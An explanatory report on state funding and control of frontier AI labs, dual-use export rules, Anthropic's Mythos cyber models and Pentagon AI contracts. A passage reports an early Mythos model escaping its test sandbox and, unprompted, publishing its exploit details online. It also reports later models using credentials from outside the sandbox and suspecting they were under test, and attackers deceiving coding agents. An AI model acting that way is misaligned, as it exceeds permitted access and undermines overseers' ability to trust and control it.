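# Government funding and control of frontier AI labs on national security grounds, and the dual-use nature of their models

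## What dual-use means, and how a state can pay for or direct an AI lab

Governments buy from, invest in, restrict and sometimes give orders to frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They mostly justify these measures on national security grounds. The measures have multiplied since 2025, above all in the United States, where the government both buys the labs' products and has limited who else may use them. Much of the dispute is about a property of the models that officials call dual-use. For example, a model that helps a programmer find and repair a fault in a bank's software can also help a thief find the same fault.

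### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract or plan an experiment. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of keeping up with the leaders increases by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. It also reports that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power, or compute, behind frontier systems.

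In early December 2026 the leading American models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family from Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit. All three companies released new flagships within a ten-day span in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which model leads depends on the week and the test. In mid-November Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of general ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Two weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity.

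xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, is harder to place. Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed it under the name SpaceXAI, and in October 2026 Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported a further change to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". In August Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) had counted SpaceX and Meta among the elite again. Musk himself seems to have been less sure. That same month he reportedly renamed a chat group of his engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", a detail that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) took from The New York Times. SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors.

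The Chinese labs closest to the American ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Stanford HAI (2026) placed Alibaba and DeepSeek in the top tier of a public leaderboard in March 2026, a little behind Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

### Dual-use in export law

Dual-use is a term in export control, the body of law that limits sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, as summarized on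 its law portal EUR-Lex, covers items, including software and technology, "that can be used for both civil and military purposes".

Read literally, either definition covers lorries, radios and most of what a hardware shop sells, so regulators use lists to narrow it. The EU's list has ten categories, from nuclear materials through electronics, computers and information security to aerospace, and exporters need permission to sell anything on it outside the Union. They also need permission to sell an unlisted item if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. American law works in a similar way, but its dual-use regulations also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones.

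An exporter has to ask what the item is, who wants it, and what they want it for. The answers are fairly clear for a physical item such as a machine tool.

### Why a general AI model fits badly

A control list can use technical specifications to distinguish a fire brigade's thermal camera from a missile's. A general-purpose model can't be sorted this way, because the same weights, the numbers set during training, produce every answer for both the hospital and the air force. A lab can't remove the military part before export, but it can put safeguards around the whole model and loosen them for some customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

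Users decide what a model is used for, and the lab may not know. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators told Anthropic's commercial coding agent that the job was defensive security testing, then gave it an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also invented results, so people had to check its output by hand. Defenders want the same abilities, such as reading code quickly and searching without rest. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be repaired before they could use it.

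Published model weights are files that people can download and redistribute "freely and indefinitely", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares them to encryption software, whose export the United States tried to prevent in the 1990s. According to the paper, export rules work reasonably well for material, traceable goods such as centrifuges, but less well for code. The United States had largely dismantled its encryption controls by 2000. The comparison is limited because encryption software runs on any laptop. Copying Kimi K3 costs almost nothing, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and whoever downloads it still has to find and pay for the hardware to run it.

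Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the weights stay on servers that the lab owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, and the lab can cut any of them off. American officials restricted advanced chips bound for China from October 2022, added the weights of the most advanced closed models in a January 2025 rule, and in June 2026 extended export controls to simply using a running model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes that last step as novel.

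### Executive Order 14110 and its threshold

President Biden applied the term to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) reproduces in full. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: substantially easing a non-expert's path to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

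Export lawyers use "dual-use" to contrast civil with military uses, but Biden's executive order used it to contrast useful with dangerous ones. The order's third example concerns the model's own behavior, regardless of who uses it.

Nobody can measure the abilities of a model before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as an interim test for which models had to be reported. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one with twenty-six zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their testers had found when they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The 10^26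 figure only triggered reporting, though people often quote it as the definition of a dual-use model. A model could meet that definition with less training computation.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that whether an AI system becomes a weapon depends on capability, intent and context, and that a single number for compute captures none of these. They point to Ukraine's army, which runs models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and to a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These are good examples of military AI that a compute rule misses, but they are less relevant to the order, which aimed at general models and deliberately left narrow target-recognition systems outside its definition. *Beyond the Binary* takes the milder view that size is an imperfect proxy but that substantially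 larger models are often more capable. Gupta and Reddie also explain that officials like compute as a measure because it can be counted and traced through supply chains and data centres.

One proposal defines "weaponization" by intentional use or by "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, regardless of the developer's intent. This definition would cover small but dangerous systems. But the capability test would also class any model that can write working attacks on unknown software flaws as a weapon, even one that a security team uses to test its own network, so it leaves the dual-use problem unresolved.

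President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In another order later that month, he told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The January 2025 rule on model weights also used the 10^26 threshold, but the new administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 returned to the idea of a special category, "covered frontier models", which it defines by cyber ability in classified tests, with no fixed compute figure. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens this treatment to that of sensors, lasers and avionics, which have long been on international dual-use lists.

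### Why a state steps in

The first reason is military advantage. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sent to national security agencies on 5 June, Trump set the aim of keeping "technical overmatch" against adversaries and ordered that the most advanced models reach national security staff without delay.

The second is to deny the capability to rivals. The same memorandum tells agencies to help companies guard their models against theft and "malicious distillation", which means training a copycat model on the answers of a better one. In January 2025, Biden had similarly argued in *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) that building AI at home would help keep powerful future systems out of adversaries' hands.

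The third is fear of depending on a supplier that the state does not control. Washington's supplier is a domestic company. In his memorandum, Trump complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and requires that no company be able to switch off a system on which the armed forces rely. Most other countries depend on a supplier that answers to a foreign government. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these countries to Europe before Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe paid for because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis despite their alliance.

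These reasons sometimes conflict. An army that wants the best model quickly, from several vendors, benefits from a large and profitable industry, but rules that keep the model from foreigners take customers away from that industry.

### The tools, in order of reach

States have a fairly short list of instruments. From the lightest hold on a company to the heaviest, they are:

1. Purchase. Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could bring in advanced models from several vendors.
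2. Grants and cheap inputs, such as land or compute. The IndiaAI Mission, as Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes it, supports Indian developers with public funding and access to compute.
3. Shareholding. The US government owns part of the chipmaker Intel.
4. Restriction of access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models; it withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).
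5. Exclusion from contracts. In March 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War) labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) records. Such a finding lets agencies shut out a supplier whose product they consider a danger to government systems.
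6. Compulsion. Biden based the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.
7. Ownership. A government could take over a lab outright, which is nationalization in the strict sense. Kalash thinks a seizure of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind unlikely in most democracies, and none has happened.

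The ranking is rough, because a licence requirement can affect a company more in a week than a small shareholding does in ten years. Faced with such a requirement, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice.

Kalash argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, because it starts with tools such as equity, subsidies, procurement and export controls. This definition is very broad, since by the same standard a government would be nationalizing any company it buys from. Other writers use "soft nationalization" for growing state control without a change of owner, which at least separates ownership from control.

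Government funding of an AI lab does not always bring control. Kalash recommends small non-voting stakes, held in a separate public fund that has almost no control over the labs and no say over what their models produce. A government can also exercise control without providing money. Under Executive Order 14110, the government demanded reports from companies without paying for them, and the access order of June 2026 cost Anthropic sales. Purchase contracts can include controls too. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to write the ban on remote shut-off into their contracts and, so far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

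Buying shares in an AI lab to gain influence over it can also make a state a weaker regulator. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break up its market power.

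## Claude Mythos: the same skill finds and exploits software flaws

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are an example of dual-use technology. The company withheld the first of them from the public in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding software flaws, called vulnerabilities, and working out how an intruder could use them. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit.

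### A release to selected partners

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In testing, they saw it discover and exploit "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives this as the main reason for holding the model back. The abilities that help defenders could also speed up attacks if anyone could buy them. Anthropic adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, did not require the decision.

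The company started a programme for defenders instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a competing AI developer. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and the terms limited all users to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

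On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. A week later it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though a US government order soon interrupted access to both. Since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic announced the current versions on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

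### Finding, proving and repairing

A vulnerability is usually a situation the programmer did not foresee, so to find one, a person or a model has to understand what the code does in every case. Proving that the flaw matters means triggering that situation and watching what the program does, and such a proof is often the beginning of an exploit. Fixing the flaw takes the same understanding, because the repair has to rule out the bad case without breaking the good ones. A careful engineer then reruns the proof to check that it no longer works.

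Defenders have good reason to ask for a working exploit, which is also what an attacker wants. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, already receive a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and a report that doesn't demonstrate the flaw wastes their time.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never produced a working exploit. Opus 4.6 was therefore mainly useful to defenders, which is not true of Mythos Preview.

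Because the same skill can serve attack or defense, Anthropic sorts risky requests into three classes for filtering. Uses that would very rarely have a harmless reason, such as writing a computer worm, are prohibited. Exploit development is "high risk dual use" because some people have a good reason for it but the harm could be large. Searching for vulnerabilities is dual use because most people who ask are doing honest work. Anthropic monitored all three classes for the partners of Project Glasswing but blocked none, because it had already checked who the partners were.

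Fable, the public version, blocks requests for exploits and for penetration testing (simulated attacks that companies commission against their own networks), and an older model answers them instead. The filter checks only the text of a request, which may be the same whether the network's owner or a thief wrote it, so a filter strict enough to stop thieves will also block some honest security staff. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

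Attackers also lie about their purpose, so labs now vet customers as well as their requests. In August 2026, hackers misled the coding agent Cursor about a break-in and used it against seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

### What the tests measured

Many older tests of cyber skill are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges from a public set called Cybench, and it succeeded every time. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known weakness in real open-source code from a general description, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 67%.

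Anthropic then built a harder test from the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, repaired in version 148. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes from version 147. The goal was an exploit that took control of the browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. The test was narrow, because nearly every success relied on the same two flaws and the set-up left out the browser's outer layers of protection. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models after Anthropic removed the two flaws.

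*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two tests of exploit writing that academic groups have since published. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Software scores each attempt, with no human or AI judge. Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the standard set-up. ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both tests. The ExploitBench team checked the transcripts of the ExploitBench runs, and the ExploitGym figures come from runs with some standard protections switched off.

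The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a whole attack. It built a practice corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 linked steps to take over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

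The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it and gives it a way in, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model solved it a month later in three of ten attempts.

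In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used The Last Ones again to test Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with closed American models. A dash marks a figure that the testers did not give.

| Model and date of result (2026) | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete runs in ten attempts |
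|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | – | 6 |
| Strongest closed US models, July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), July | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), July | 11 | – |

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster estimate, and that AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

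Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos can do. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) on his blog Schneier on Security, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and records the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The critics have a fair case on finding flaws, and Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of them. The evidence for a jump is stronger on writing exploits, where ExploitBench shows a gap between Mythos Preview and every other model tested by May.

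### Newer versions

The later Mythos models improved more slowly at first. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on tasks such as exploit development. In September, it said Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests.

The headline test for Mythos 5.2 is CVE Rediscovery, which measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 89.6%, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that a test built on known flaws makes it hard to tell discovery from memory. According to Mediasat, Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber tests. If so, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, now has the skill that kept Mythos Preview off the market in April,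 and safeguards provide most of the protection that secrecy did before.

Anthropic also compares Mythos 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test called CyScenarioBench, where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. Each lab's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

A model can also use this skill against the company that built it. Anthropic tests its models inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that a program should not be able to escape. During one test of an early Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did, and then, without being told to, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. Anthropic has since measured this tendency with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model can solve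 only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced, more often than other recent Claude models, a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Mythos Preview's early finds included a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of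 all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

The open-source part of the work is easier for outsiders to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate is high, but it covers about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic hired the firms.

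Repair has gone much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had received reports of 1,596 flaws and repaired 97, according to figures reproduced on the security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November the totals were 5,087 and 629. The repaired share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In May Anthropic attributed the low repair count partly to timing, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw is made public. That explanation was weaker by November, although many of the reports were still recent. The count is also low because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check may be mistaken.

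The pace of repairs depends on the people who make them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair. Companies that fix their own code are faster. Users of Claude Security, which then ran on a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

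Schneier objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while it withheld the details. Anthropic's reason is that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can compare with the full details once the disclosure period ends. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the fingerprint, but doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

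### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. But fuzzers are now a standard part of protecting open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think language models will follow the same path, because defenders can find and fix flaws before they release the code. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if labs release such models carelessly.

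The Firefox results support part of this view. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But he also said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. So code that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain flaws that the next model can find, and defenders keep their advantage only if they get each new model no later than attackers do.

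The argument that Mythos helps attackers more than defenders is that repairs take time. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a repair has to go through a maintainer and then reach every user. Attackers can also learn from a published repair that older copies of the program are vulnerable. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios. Few organisations install updates that quickly. After its April test, AISI recommended the usual precautions of installing updates regularly, controlling who has access and keeping good records.

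Limited release helps defenders only if enough of them are included. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The project had about 200 members at that point. So far the evidence is much more encouraging for companies that own their code and employ engineers to act on what a model finds than for the volunteer projects on which many of those companies depend.

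### How long the lead lasts

The value of holding a model back depends on how much time it gains. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Those models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control, since nobody can recall them after release. In July, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint British and American tests. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6.

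Closed models appeared to have a longer lead in writing exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on 20 on average. The testers called their results preliminary and ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 than on the other models. Together, the results suggest that open-weight models can soon carry out a routine attack on a weak network but take longer to become able to break into well-maintained software.

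A lead also helps only if people fix flaws in the meantime. Nearly 4,500 reported open-source flaws had no known fix in November, so a six-month lead would leave many of them open.

### Biology

Biology raises the same problem, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants a weapon. Mythos 5.2, for example, developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of viruses that deliver gene therapy, and modelled 28 of 34 shells accurately. Anthropic's filter therefore blocks most biology research tasks in Fable, and scientists who need help with them have to apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme.

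Defenders are worse off in biology than in software, because nobody can patch the human body overnight. But an attacker has to do physical work, and the evidence on how much AI helps with that is mixed. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because the participants had to do the work by hand. But the trial covered only beginners, a group that size could be too small to reveal a modest effect, and the models date from mid-2025.

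Anthropic worries more about people who already have money and skill. A model reaches its CB-1 threshold if it could help substantially with existing chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it could do so with new ones. In April Anthropic judged that the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

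In its September system card for Opus 5.5, an everyday product, Anthropic treated that model too as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had still not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

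## The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs, 2025 to 2026

The same AI model can read code quickly, sort intelligence reports and track spare parts, and the US armed forces want all of these abilities. The Pentagon has obtained them mainly by purchase. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 it announced that eight companies would supply AI to its classified computer networks. The Pentagon's spending commitments in public records add up to a small fraction of the advertised sums.

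### How the labs became military suppliers

Defence money helped build Silicon Valley. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), the Pentagon and Silicon Valley drifted apart in the 1990s as technology companies turned to consumers. In 2015 the defence secretary, Ash Carter, went to Stanford University to ask for the industry's help. He also opened an office near Google's headquarters to sign contracts within months instead of years.

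In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video for the military, and Google did not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, continued the work, and Maven is now a permanent military programme. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" use from its terms of service in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025.

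The first large award to a frontier lab went to OpenAI on 16 June 2025. The Department of Defense's daily contract list, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes the task as prototype AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains" (combat and office work). The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to bring its separate AI efforts together. OpenAI's own announcement (2025) emphasised non-combat uses, such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence.

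On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four companies were to develop "agentic workflows", in which software agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions it had in mind. The choice of xAI was awkward because its chatbot, Grok, had recently produced several antisemitic comments, and President Trump had threatened that summer to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies.

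### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The Pentagon made all four awards through "other transaction agreements", which are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook of standard terms for ordinary federal purchases. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, explains that the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper". They can negotiate who owns the data and how closely officials may inspect the company's costs. This appeals to companies that dislike the government's accounting rules or worry about their intellectual property.

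The Pentagon can use such an agreement for a prototype only if it meets one of four legal conditions. An AI lab can easily meet the condition that a "nontraditional" defence contractor take part, since that category is broad enough to include Microsoft. If the Pentagon picked the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, it can order full production from the same company without a new competition. A small prototype agreement can therefore be worth much more to a lab than the agreement itself pays.

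Pentagon spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for buying software. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged their use in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The auditors found that the Pentagon does not know how many of its prototypes have led to production. Of 18 weapons programmes they reviewed that had begun under these agreements, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts gave them a better view of costs and reduced the risk of overpaying.

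### What a ceiling of $200 million means

When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998. That is 1% of the agreement's ceiling, the most the Pentagon can pay under it. It obligated the same sum to Google and to Anthropic. These figures come from the Department of Defense and HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. The other 99% depends on whether the Pentagon orders more work.

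OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award has come to look more like the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, which advertise huge totals, run for years and guarantee only a small part. In June 2025 Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the award with those contracts, apparently because OpenAI was due to finish in July 2026. By 31 March 2026 the end date had moved to June 2027, and the total HigherGov listed for the award was still about $2.0 million. HigherGov copies official data and may omit later or secret orders, so the true figure could be higher. It lists a larger sum, $3.5 million, fully obligated, for a little-noticed October 2025 agreement under which OpenAI supplies AI training to US Cyber Command.

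Spending on large contracts often falls short of the ceiling. The Army agreed to pay Microsoft up to $21.9 billion over ten years for augmented-reality headsets, but ran into technical trouble and cut the programme back. By April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion.

### What the labs agreed to do

Little was publicly known about the agreements' contents until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The news site had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out much of the text.

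Under all four agreements, the labs give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief officials on how well their models perform and what they expect future ones to do. In return, the labs may receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. The labs also agreed to join tabletop exercises, which are crisis simulations played out in a meeting room. Google was to hold seminars on responsible use and brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

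The technical work is mainly adapting existing models. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on specialised material, which costs far less than training a new one.

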